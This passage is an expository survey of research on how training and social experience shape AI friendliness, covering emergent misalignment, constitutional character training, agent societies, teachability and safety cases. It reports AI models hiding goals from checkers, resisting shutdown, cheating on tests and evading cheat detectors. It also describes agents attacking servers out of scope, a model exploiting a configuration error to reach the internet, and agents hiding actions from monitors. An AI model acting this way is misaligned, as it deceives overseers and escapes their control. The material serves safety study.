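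The pessimist answers that such pride still needs occasional contact with people who can object, because people's judgment often deteriorates when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for three decades and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But the optimist admits that Lee's power was never absolute, and there are counterexamples. Byrnes concludes that some forms of pride can survive an extreme difference in power, but arise only under certain conditions, which designers would have to identify.

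Parents may be a better example for the defenders than rulers. Most parents get up at night to feed a newborn, although it cannot punish them and nobody else is watching. They do so because they love the child, who is entirely in their power. This suggests that designers should copy more than the drives that help equals cooperate. An AI with something like parental love might treat people well even without any check on it. It might also decide what was best for them, as parents do, which is close to Sparrow's worry that we would live as its pets.

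Blake and colleagues' demand that we treat a social robot as an equal is harder to apply here. People can treat a robot as an equal while it is weaker than they are or about as strong, and it may learn to treat them the same way. Once the robot is much stronger than people, it decides whether they remain equals.

One way to apply Potapov and Rodionov's idea of gradual development is to give an AI power in small steps and watch how it behaves after each one. This would reveal an AI whose behavior openly worsened as it gained power. But people could run such tests only while they could still withdraw that power, and Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until they no longer could.

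The remaining answer is to make sure that every AI has equals. If many AIs of similar strength grew up together, each might have to respect the others, much as people do. Humans would be the weakest members of that society, and would benefit only if the AIs also kept one another from harming humans. The AIs might instead cooperate against humans, a possibility that experiments with groups of AI agents have begun to examine.

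## What experiments on present AI systems show

Pei Wang's argument concerns systems that keep learning as long as they run, but large language models do most of their learning before anyone uses them. After post-training, developers usually stop changing a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, and release it.

A language model's behaviour can still change after release. A hospital assistant built on one responds to its context, which includes the hospital's instructions and the conversation so far, so the same parameters can produce different behaviour in a different context. Some assistants also keep notes between conversations, so what a patient said in March may affect an answer in June. The hospital can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little more on examples the hospital chooses. Fine-tuning is the closest of these to the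 continued learning Pei Wang has in mind, because it changes the parameters.

Researchers can observe what a model writes or chooses, but they have to infer what goals, if any, it has. A language model has no list of goals like the one in NARS. If its answers get worse after further training, the training may have changed its goals, its concepts, or only the character it plays in conversation. Experiments can therefore show how far an AI's behavior depends on its training, but they seldom show which of these changed.

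### Reading about AI

Language models learn about AI from what people have written about it, including novels in which machines turn on their makers and research papers that warn of this. A model might learn from these texts how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training models from scratch, for about $35,000 each. The models all had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, and were trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They differed only in their training text about AI.

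Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed nearly everything about AI, using a list of terms that included "HAL 9000" and the names of AI companies. They replaced the removed text, about 9% of the total, with more of the remaining text. They trained the other two models on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

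Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, a model designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from the people who check. The bad option always offers something that would help with many different goals, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the invented documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and none of the invented documents dealt with them.

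The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The last column gives the rates after the models went through the same post-training, which used about two million example conversations and a further stage that trained them to prefer the better of two answers. The last row is for an extra model that was trained on text about misbehaving AI only in the final tenth of its original training.

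| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Misbehaving AI added only near the end | 67% | 60% | 45% |

Training on text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. This effect carried over to the textbook questions, and most of it remained after post-training. The effect of text about misbehaving AI is harder to interpret. A model choosing at random would pick the bad option half the time, so the third model's score of 51% doesn't show a tendency toward bad conduct. The model may only have lost a slight tendency toward good conduct, and it did no worse than the ordinary model on the textbook questions. The 67%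 in the last row is clearer evidence that such text can make a model worse.

After post-training, the third model made bad choices 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has met a kind of bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it later, perhaps as a bank clerk who has studied fraud sees more quickly what a rule against it forbids. But the model that read fewer of the same documents near the end of its training stayed worse than the ordinary one. Nobody has a well-tested explanation for why similar reading improved the final model in one case and made it worse in the other. This supports Pei Wang's warning that a teacher needs to understand how a system processes what it is told.

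Tice and colleagues trained the models on another 1.9 million conversations about programming and multiple-choice questions, which had nothing to do with safety. The models mostly kept their earlier level of misconduct, so an AI can learn a good deal more without its conduct changing much, at least on this test.

The experiment has limits as evidence about upbringing. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, which such small models could hardly attempt. Tice and colleagues could afford to train each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. The invented documents also resembled the test questions. The benefit was much smaller when the documents were replaced with stories about virtuous AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind and steadfast AI companion. The models also scored similarly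 on general personality tests of traits such as agreeableness. They may have learned what an AI does in certain dilemmas without acquiring a good character.

Since all the models had the same design, the results cannot show whether design or experience matters more. They support the claim that experience influences an AI's friendliness, but not Pei Wang's stronger claim that it is the main means of producing friendliness. They also show that developers have a good deal of control over this influence. Tice and colleagues spent about $500 to generate a billion tokens of invented text. Adding half a billion tokens of such text at the end of the original training cut bad choices on the article questions to 1% before post-training and 15% after it.

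### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on flawed code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the broad change, and what the answers implied about the assistant who wrote them seems to have mattered.

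Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with four models. Another model scored their answers to open questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better conduct. Training on insecure code lowered GPT-4.1's score from 93 to 42, GPT-4o's from 93 to 68, and those of two Qwen models from 93 to 61 and from 89 to 54. When trained on secure code instead, the GPT models did not get worse, but the Qwen models fell to 82 and 84, so part of their decline came from fine-tuning itself.

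Training on the same flawed code lowered GPT-4.1's score by twice as many points as GPT-4o's. The effect of an experience therefore seems to depend on the system that has it, as Pei Wang's critics would expect. But the two models probably differed in earlier training as well as construction, so the result doesn't cleanly separate the effects of design and upbringing.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that other kinds of bad training can also affect a model's behaviour beyond the subject it was trained on. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. After learning to give bad advice about cars, one model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Training on subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than training on absurdly wrong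 advice. The effect also appeared when they trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each answer and the model learns to produce answers that score well. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the scores probably strengthened a bad character the model had already learned from earlier training text, rather than teaching it a new one.

They found support for this explanation inside GPT-4o. One pattern of internal activity, which they named the "toxic persona", became stronger in the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original model caused misbehavior, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved that model's behavior. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a further finding that models learn a broad change of character more easily than a narrow one. A model learning to give bad advice about cars, for example, can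 learn to give bad advice in general, without also learning to limit it to cars. Similarly, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that had learned traits such as malice or flattery in one field, like health, showed them in others. The malicious models still scored about as well as before on a test of general knowledge.

Costa and Vicente think a switch from a good character to a bad one is only part of the explanation. They asked models to play 100 different people and answer questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Before this training, GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme answers 19% of the time. After training on insecure code, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Its answers when playing the same person also became less consistent. The training seems to have damaged the model's ability to play any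 character with nuance, and a developer could not repair that just by restoring the right character.

### How long the damage lasts

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that training on about 200 good examples was enough to suppress the bad behavior of a model that had been trained on insecure code. This looks encouraging for correcting badly trained AI systems, but the researchers could confirm the improvement only on the questions they asked the model.

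Dubiński and colleagues took models that had been trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models then behaved well on the usual test questions but still misbehaved when the questions were changed to resemble the insecure-code training, for example by asking for the answer in the form of Python code. The same thing happened when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. When 20% of the examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but to 22% when it was told to answer in the form of code.

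In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model then gave no bad answers to users who complained of being bored on a road trip, but nearly 9% of its answers were bad when users were bored on a fishing trip. Few people would think to look for such a connection, so a hospital that retrained a faulty assistant could test it on a thousand ordinary requests and still not discover that it misbehaved whenever a patient mentioned the sea.

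Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust as these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models switched between good and bad conduct as the training examples alternated, with no stable internal change to match. It concludes that the observed misconduct may partly reflect the choice of test questions and incidental features of the data, such as answer length. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* mentions another objection, that real products get varied training rather than training on one narrow kind of data. Dubiński and colleagues partly answer this, because they still found some misconduct when only 5% of the examples contained insecure code. But in a more realistic test, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, though they did become more deceptive and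 more likely to sabotage oversight.

Even on the sceptical reading, the conduct of these models is easy to change, which makes it hard to guarantee. Good early training gave little protection. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, and all four became misaligned, including the one previously trained on a lot of text about well-behaved AI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that earlier safety training gave some protection when the harmful training used reinforcement learning, but none when it used written examples.

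### Training a character on purpose

Developers increasingly try to give a model a consistent character. They describe the character in a document, such as Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models, and choose training meant to produce it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well a character formed in this way holds up when later training rewards the model for acting against it.

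Researchers wrote a short constitution for gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI has released for anyone to modify. Its five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on a test, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses to six others. The model had no preference about cheese before training, so the cheese rule made it easy to see whether the training worked. The model first learned from documents that described the rules in various settings, then from examples of answers that followed them. Finally, another model judged its answers against the constitution and rewarded the ones that complied.

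After this training, the model nearly always chose the right cheese. It also gave fewer harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems and cheated less on some simple tasks, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that only counted words like "grateful". But it cheated about as often as before on difficult programming tasks, and in a test of harmful actions by AI agents, two of the three versions behaved somewhat worse than the original.

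Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics, and did the same to the original gpt-oss-20b for comparison. Before this training, the original gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of new disguised requests. After 60 steps, it did so for 82%. The model with the constitution reached 60% in that time, and after 120 steps the two were about level. When Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding it for following the constitution on some of its other requests, it still reached 65%. The character slowed the change but did not prevent it. The delay did not come specifically from the rule against harm, since a model whose constitution lacked that rule changed about as slowly.

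The models also differed in how they explained their harmful answers in the reasoning they wrote out before replying. In 92% of its harmful answers, the model with the constitution argued that its rules did not cover the request, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in only 34% of cases and often gave no justification at all. The behavior of the model with the constitution resembles representation drift, because it still had a rule against helping with serious harm but no longer treated the knife as covered by it. However, the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. The model might have given a harmful answer anyway and supplied an excuse because its training had taught it to mention its rules.

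In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with a constitution also learned to cheat. Programs that look for cheating caught fewer of these models' cheats than of the original model's. If this holds more widely, character training could make some misconduct less common but other misconduct harder to detect.

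Parts of the character survived. The models with a constitution still cheated less on tasks like the thank-you note. After learning to answer disguised requests, they lied hardly more than before, whereas the original model lied more often. Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions with and without reasons for their rules and found little difference, though they note that another team found in 2026 that explaining the reasons helps good behaviour carry over to new situations. Other studies they cite had mixed results on how durable such training is. In one, its effects lasted through further training meant to make the model harmless, but in another, a small amount of conflicting data erased them.

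All the harmful experience in these experiments came from rewards that people chose, so developers could in principle avoid it. In practice, they may reward cheating by accident, because a program that grades a million answers will accept some that only look correct. To control an AI's education, developers therefore need to check both its constitution and what its training actually rewards.

### Can a closed society of agents stay safe?

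In the experiments described so far, each model learned from material that people had prepared. Pei Wang's claim also covers the others an AI interacts with, and AI agents now sometimes learn from one another. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a society of such agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution (learning from what the agents themselves produce), complete isolation (no correction from people or any other outside source) and constant safety. The lead author, Chenxu Wang, is not the Pei Wang of the earlier sections.

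The proof represents the human standard of safety as π*, which gives the probability that an ideally safe agent would produce each possible text. Let Θₜ be the state of all the agents after t rounds of learning. In an isolated society, the next state depends only on the present state and on chance, so no new information about the standard can enter. A theorem known as the data processing inequality then gives

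I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

Here I measures how much information the agents' state contains about the standard. The inequality is like the limit on copying a recipe from person to person, where no copy can contain more information about the original than the copy it was made from.

Wang, Li and colleagues say this shows that information about safety inevitably decays, but the formula's "less than or equal to" sign also allows the information to stay the same. The dispensing program with the fixed dose cap, for example, would lose no information about that cap, however long it ran alone.

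An agent can also have information about the standard without behaving well. If it worked out what the standard required in every case and then did the opposite, it would carry as much information about the standard as an agent that obeyed. So the inequality alone doesn't prove that an isolated society will become unsafe, or that a society with plenty of information about safety will behave well.

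Wang, Li and colleagues also explain how safe behaviour might disappear. In each round, the agents produce N texts and learn from them. If each text has probability p of containing a certain kind of safe answer, the chance that none of them contains it is (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose hospital agents produce 1,000 texts in a round, and one text in 1,000, on average, warns about a rare drug reaction. There is a 37% chance that the warning will be missing from that round. If one text in 100 contained it, the chance would be about 0.004%. The researchers assume that when a kind of answer and everything similar to it are missing, the agents become less likely to give that answer in the next round. It is then more likely to be missing again, and the agents may eventually forget it.

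This is a plausible danger for safety rules that seldom apply. But the conclusion depends on the added assumption and on some safe behaviour already being that rare. Rare harmful answers can vanish by the same process. Wang, Li and colleagues' measure also counts a society as departing from the safety standard if its agents settle on a few harmless replies, because an ideal agent would give a wider range of them. Agents that answered every question with "Please ask a nurse" would score badly, though they would be more unhelpful than dangerous. The formal result is that isolated societies "typically" get worse, which is weaker than the impossibility the paper announces.

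The theorem does not apply once somebody outside can correct the agents. Wang, Li and colleagues themselves propose an external checker that removes unsafe texts before the agents learn from them. A society of hospital agents would normally receive corrections from doctors, patients and regulators. The theorem does not address whether their corrections would be good enough, which is a practical question.

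### What happened in groups of agents

Wang, Li and colleagues also tested small groups of agents built on Qwen3-8B, an open model. In one system, one agent made up questions and another learned to solve them, and each agent's results helped to train the other. In a second system, the agents discussed topics with one another and stored summaries in a memory. Both systems ran for 20 rounds without outside correction. After each round, the researchers tried to jailbreak the agents with 50 harmful requests. They also asked 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

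In the system that learned from questions, the average harmfulness of answers to the attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the agents became less truthful. The system with shared memory resisted the attacks better, but it also got worse, and its truthfulness fell more steeply. The researchers suggest that agents that summarise one another's conversations may pass on and reinforce mistakes.

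The first system began with a score of 3.6, so the attacks were already producing quite harmful answers before the agents had learned anything from each other. The decline in safety may also have had little to do with the agents' interaction, because training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety even when it learns alone, as an earlier section reported. The researchers describe no comparison with a single agent that received the same amount of further training, which they would have needed to separate the two effects. The society they tested was also very small, consisting of a questioner and a solver.

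Their other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent there invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined it and wrote scriptures for it. In another thread, an agent proposed destroying human civilisation. The agents that replied did not object, and some added details, framing them as academic discussion. Elsewhere, an agent answered a call for AIs to overthrow humanity by repeating the same compliment about its "insightful architecture".

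These cases show that agents can encourage one another in falsehoods and dangerous talk. But the researchers chose them as examples and do not report how often agents objected or behaved sensibly. In one case they classify as collusion, an agent published a secret access key. Other agents joked about it, but they also warned everyone not to use the key and advised its owner to replace it. The agents that invented a religion about lobsters may also have been playing a game, since language models are trained on many jokes. It is also doubtful that Moltbook is as isolated as the theorem requires, because people set up the agents and can tell them what to do.

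At least one serious incident has occurred outside such studies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of the company Hugging Face even though they had noted in their reasoning that this was out of scope, according to Khursheed and colleagues' summary of an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident shows that agents can break rules they know about, but not whether the presence of other agents made them more likely to do so.

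Researchers could test whether company itself affects friendliness by giving copies of one model the same amount of further experience on the same topics. Some copies would learn alone, some among well-behaved agents, and some among badly behaved agents. The researchers would then test each copy individually, with and without its companions present. They could repeat the experiment with a different model to see how much the design mattered. None of the studies described here included such an experiment, so they provide much weaker evidence about social life than about the content of training.

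Training data and social environment overlap, because people wrote most of the text that language models are trained on. If "social environment" includes texts, the experiments of Tice and colleagues already show that it has a strong effect. But a model takes no part in the conversations it is trained on, and nobody in them reacts to what it does. It also lacks the inborn social drives that Byrnes thinks a child needs in order to learn from such reactions. For present language models, then, the best-supported form of Pei Wang's claim is that friendliness depends heavily on the training material, much of which developers can choose. Developers have the least control over that material when a model keeps learning from users and other agents after its release.

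## What designers can aim at without a guarantee

Developers can influence how an AI behaves without being certain of the result, so it makes sense to treat friendliness as a matter of degree. Suppose one hospital assistant is rude to one patient in a hundred, while another is always polite but gives one patient in a million a lethal dose. Neither is completely friendly, and to say which is friendlier, we have to consider both how often each one fails and how much harm its failures do.

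Researchers who have given up on certainty have proposed other aims. The table shows what each would require and how people could tell that it had failed.

| Aim | What designers have to do | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Better odds | Combine many measures that each seem likely to help | Perhaps only in a disaster, since nobody can measure the odds |
| Goals that settle down or change slowly | Limit how far each revision can move the AI's goals | Later versions would differ from earlier ones by more than the limit |
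| A low estimated risk | Estimate the chance of failure and keep reducing it | Failures would happen more often than the estimate allows |
| Bounded alignment, or conduct as good as a decent person's | Raise the AI with sound values from the start | The people it affects would often find its conduct unacceptable |
| Teachability, or a lasting ability to learn from correction | Test the AI's response to correction each time it changes itself | It would need more correction than before to change the same behaviour |

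### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt hope to make AGIs "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly", though they think nobody can estimate how much their nine measures would help. Three of the measures concern design. One is to build an AGI that can draw on every kind of memory people use in moral judgement. For example, a nurse who has to give a frightened man bad news may remember a similar patient, share the man's fear, reason from a rule about honesty, and follow habits formed over years on the ward. Goertzel and Pitt think a morally mature mind has to balance all of these.

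They would also give the AGI a few explicit top goals and let it derive the rest. This deliberately departs from the human model, because people with unchecked power often abuse it and because human empathy grows partly out of an infant's physical contact with its parents, which a robot would lack. To make a top goal stable, they would connect it to many related concepts, which could keep influencing the AGI in much the same way even if it lost the goal itself. They admit that other processes in the system might still lead it to act against its explicit goals. Finally, they would build in a strong motive to consult people and other AGIs while it rewrites itself, which would also slow its early self-improvement.

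Goertzel and Pitt recommend moral teaching suited to the AGI's stage of development. An AGI that has not yet learned to share will get little from a lecture on justice. They say its teachers should visibly follow their own rules, and explain their judgements as well as reward and scold it. They planned to try this by having human players teach characters in a computer game. They also propose connecting the AGI closely to the internet, so that it could learn from thousands of people at once.

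The other measures concern the community around the AGI. People would first have to work out which values to give it. Goertzel and Pitt want them to do this themselves, through long discussions with people they disagree with, rather than have software work out what people would want, as in coherent extrapolated volition. They cite a method in which people with opposing views explored possible futures together in detail, and which helped to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. They also want a society of AGIs with similar ethics, whose members could correct one that went wrong, although they concede that this would not work if one suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest. Finally, they want researchers to develop AGI and its ethics together, and to start soon.

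Goertzel and Pitt expect these measures together to improve the odds of friendliness, but some could work against each other. An AGI that learns from thousands of strangers will also learn from those who enjoy corrupting it. AGIs that think alike can understand and correct one another more easily, but they are more likely to share a mistake that none of them notices.

### Rules for how goals may change

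In 2024 Goertzel returned to the stability of goals and proposed "metagoals", goals about how a system's other goals may change. Some are meant to bring a self-modifying system to a point where its goals stop changing. Others let the goals keep changing but control the pace.

For the first kind he relies partly on a theorem about contractions. Let T be the rule that turns a system's present goals into its goals after the next revision, and let d measure how different two sets of goals are. T is a contraction if, for some fixed number q below 1 and any two sets of goals x and y,

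d(T(x), T(y)) ≤ q · d(x, y)

Each revision then brings any two sets of goals closer together. Under standard mathematical conditions, repeated revisions approach a single set of goals that T leaves unchanged.

Suppose a hospital assistant divides its effort between speed and patients' comfort, and w is the weight it gives to comfort. Each night it replaces w with 0.5w + 0.3. If w starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.75, then 0.675, and approaches 0.6. If w starts at 0.1, it rises to 0.35, then 0.475, and also approaches 0.6. The assistant's goals become stable, but the weight its designers first chose doesn't affect where they settle. Designers who want to keep a weight of 0.9 need a revision rule that settles at 0.9.

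The theorem also limits the total change, which can never exceed the first change divided by 1 − q. After the first night, when w has fallen by 0.15, the designers can calculate that it will never move more than 0.3 from where it started. But this holds only if the rule stays the same. In a system that learns, each day's experience may alter the rule, so designers would have to show that every rule the system might use is a contraction with nearly the same resting point.

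Controlling the pace of change requires less. If w may move by at most 0.01 a night, the assistant cannot become completely different overnight. But w could still fall from 0.9 to 0.1 in 80 nights, and staff who compared the assistant only with the previous day's version might not notice. Slow change gives people time to respond if they keep the original for comparison. Goertzel favours a flexible mixture of both kinds of metagoal. Neither kind would prevent representation drift in the assistant's concept of comfort.

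### Estimating the risk

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard discusses how hard it is to prove that an AI will behave ethically and proposes that designers instead estimate the probability of failure and minimise it. Yudkowsky had earlier criticised Hibbard's plan to teach machines about happiness from people's faces.

Hibbard also explains why the estimates will become harder to make. Engineers wrote rules for how a self-driving car should respond to a cyclist approaching beside it, and its passengers understand the street at least as well as the car does. He then imagines a company that gives everyone a talking electronic companion. The company's central AI learns from their conversations how billions of people influence one another, which is more than any human could follow. Nobody could write detailed safeguards into such a model of society. If the head of the company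 told the AI to maximise profits, it might do anything harmful that it could get away with.

The engineers' estimate of the risk could be wrong. Suppose they calculate that an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, but there is a 1% chance that they have misunderstood the system, in which case the risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, a hundred times their estimate. Reducing the calculated risk further would hardly help, so they would do better to find out whether they have misunderstood the system.

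A long record without accidents is also weak evidence that very rare failures will not happen, as the earlier failure-rate calculation showed. Hibbard's approach therefore works worst for a disaster that could happen only once, and best for frequent, minor failures, which soon reveal a bad estimate.

### Bounded alignment

Designers also have to decide how low a risk is low enough. Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that we should expect no more of AGI than of well-behaved people and trained animals. An agent has bounded alignment if almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time, even if not ideal. Minai models the term on "bounded rationality", the idea that people with limited time and knowledge make good enough decisions instead of perfect ones.

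He argues that anything better is impossible, because the abilities that make an AGI useful also make it dangerous. A robot attendant in a nursing home has to set its own intermediate goals, cope with surprises and keep learning, or it would need constant instructions. The imagination it needs to calm a confused resident with a harmless story would also let it deceive the resident's family. As it learns, it may also lose whatever good behaviour its makers gave it.

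Minai thinks that people and AGIs should be able to understand each other's minds, and that AGIs should have inborn traits that make them easier to align. He also wants moral teaching to begin with an agent's first lessons and grow with its abilities. He compares leaving moral teaching until post-training, when a language model is already highly capable, to civilising an adult raised by wolves. Tice and colleagues' experiments only partly support his case for starting early, because text about well-behaved AI also worked when it appeared only near the end of pretraining. Minai accepts that even values learned early may give way under stress or bad influence.

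His definition leaves open what "almost" means. If an assistant has a million conversations a day and behaves acceptably in 99.9% of them, it behaves unacceptably in a thousand. The definition does not distinguish between a thousand tactless remarks and a thousand wrong prescriptions.

Like Pei Wang's comparison with parents, this one leaves out how limited people's power is, and Minai himself expects AGIs to be able to copy and improve themselves. If they became much more intelligent than humans, he writes, we might be as unable to control their attitudes as chimpanzees are to control ours. We would then have to accept the risk or hope that true AGI never arrives. Bounded alignment is therefore a reasonable standard for a nursing-home robot but too low for a superintelligence.

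### Keeping an AI teachable

If friendliness depends on an education that never ends, as Pei Wang believes, the AI must remain able to learn from its teachers. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Charles Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) makes this part of what safety means for an agent that can modify itself. It calls an agent teachable if, after any series of changes it is allowed to make to itself, it can still take in new information from people, including corrections and new rules, and act on it. The paper also requires a safe agent to behave acceptably now.

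An agent could keep accepting corrections but learn less and less from them. Suppose each correction removes half of the remaining gap between what an AI hospital assistant does and what its supervisors want. After five corrections, about 3% of the gap remains. If the assistant changes itself so that each correction removes only 1%, about 95% remains after five. Both versions might behave identically today, in which case testing their current behavior would not distinguish them.

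Wang, Dorchen and Jin describe several ways in which this ability can fade:

- The agent may lose a concept that it needs in order to understand the correction. An assistant that no longer distinguishes between a patient who agrees to treatment and one who merely stays silent would treat each complaint about consent as an odd exception.
- It may give corrections less weight when it learns.
- It may adopt a rule for judging changes to itself that rejects any change that would make it easier to correct.

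An agent can become harder to correct without being hostile. Corrections often make an agent worse at its main task, at least for a while, so an agent that keeps whatever changes improve its performance may keep those that weaken the effect of correction.

A small experiment illustrates the idea by comparing two versions of a program trained to sort artificial data into classes. Training stopped at a fixed amount for the first version and continued to more than twice that amount for the second. Both versions sorted about 92% of ordinary cases correctly. After both received the same small correction, accuracy on new cases rose by 0.50 percentage points in the first version and 0.44 in the second. This difference is weak evidence because the reported margins of uncertainty are several times larger. The program also did not modify itself. The experiment shows how one might measure teachability,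 but it does not show that agents tend to lose it.

The most useful part of the proposal may be its method of measurement. Developers could take a copy of an agent, give it a fixed set of corrections, and measure how much its behaviour changes in situations the corrections did not mention. If a copy made in June needs 500 examples to drop a habit that a copy made in January dropped after 50, the developers have a warning before the agent has harmed anyone. They would have to test in many kinds of situations, because Dubiński and colleagues found that retraining could repair a model's answers to the usual questions without fixing its bad behaviour elsewhere.

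Teachability can therefore drift like any other property of a system that changes. Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a gate that allows a change to the agent only if the agent still performs well and stays above a minimum level of teachability. This minimum has to be fixed, because if each version only had to be at least 99% as teachable as the one before, a hundred changes could leave 37% of the original level. The gate also has to be outside the agent's control, for example in separate hardware or run by people who approve each change. Otherwise the agent could alter the gate too.

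A highly teachable agent can also learn bad things quickly. A thief who got access to a teachable hospital assistant could teach it to hand over drugs. The agent has to distinguish its proper teachers from everyone else, and its concept of a proper teacher may drift too. Designers could keep a list of authorised people outside the agent, as with the gate, but they cannot list in advance everything those people might wrongly teach it. So teachability preserves the chance to correct an AI's mistakes, but how well they are corrected depends on the people who teach it.

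### Safety cases

Developers who pursue any of these aims still have to decide whether a particular system is safe enough to use. In industries where accidents can kill many people, engineers often have to justify such decisions in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the argument applies only to that context, a safety case for an assistant that suggests doses to pharmacists would not cover the same assistant giving drugs to patients directly.

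In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. It proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI conceded that a case for an AI model can hardly be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

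The proposal followed several incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also began requiring staff to pause certain activities if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

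The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines that accompanied the proposal. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, check whether it recognises that it is being tested, and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter. A monitoring system should be able to stop a training run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out how a company later uses or sells the model.

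Developers might use such a case to show that a model will not harm anyone outside the company during training. They might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that staff would notice and stop an attempt to do so, and that the model is unlikely to try. Each claim would need evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out, practice alarms, and tests of earlier versions. Critics could then challenge each claim separately. The configuration error would have refuted the claim about internet access. The claim about staff noticing would also have been in doubt. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

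Because training changes the model, a safety case for training, unlike one for a finished model, has to cover a system that does not exist yet. Developers could divide the run into stages and update the case before each one, but the model might acquire a dangerous ability between reviews. The problem continues after release if the model keeps learning.

OpenAI resumed the paused training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and having teams of AI agents look for ways out. It said it had fixed the flaws the agents found. METR and Redwood had separately reported weaknesses, but had not verified OpenAI's repairs to them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and from there to public use. It also said OpenAI could not yet fully rely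 on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depended heavily on containment.

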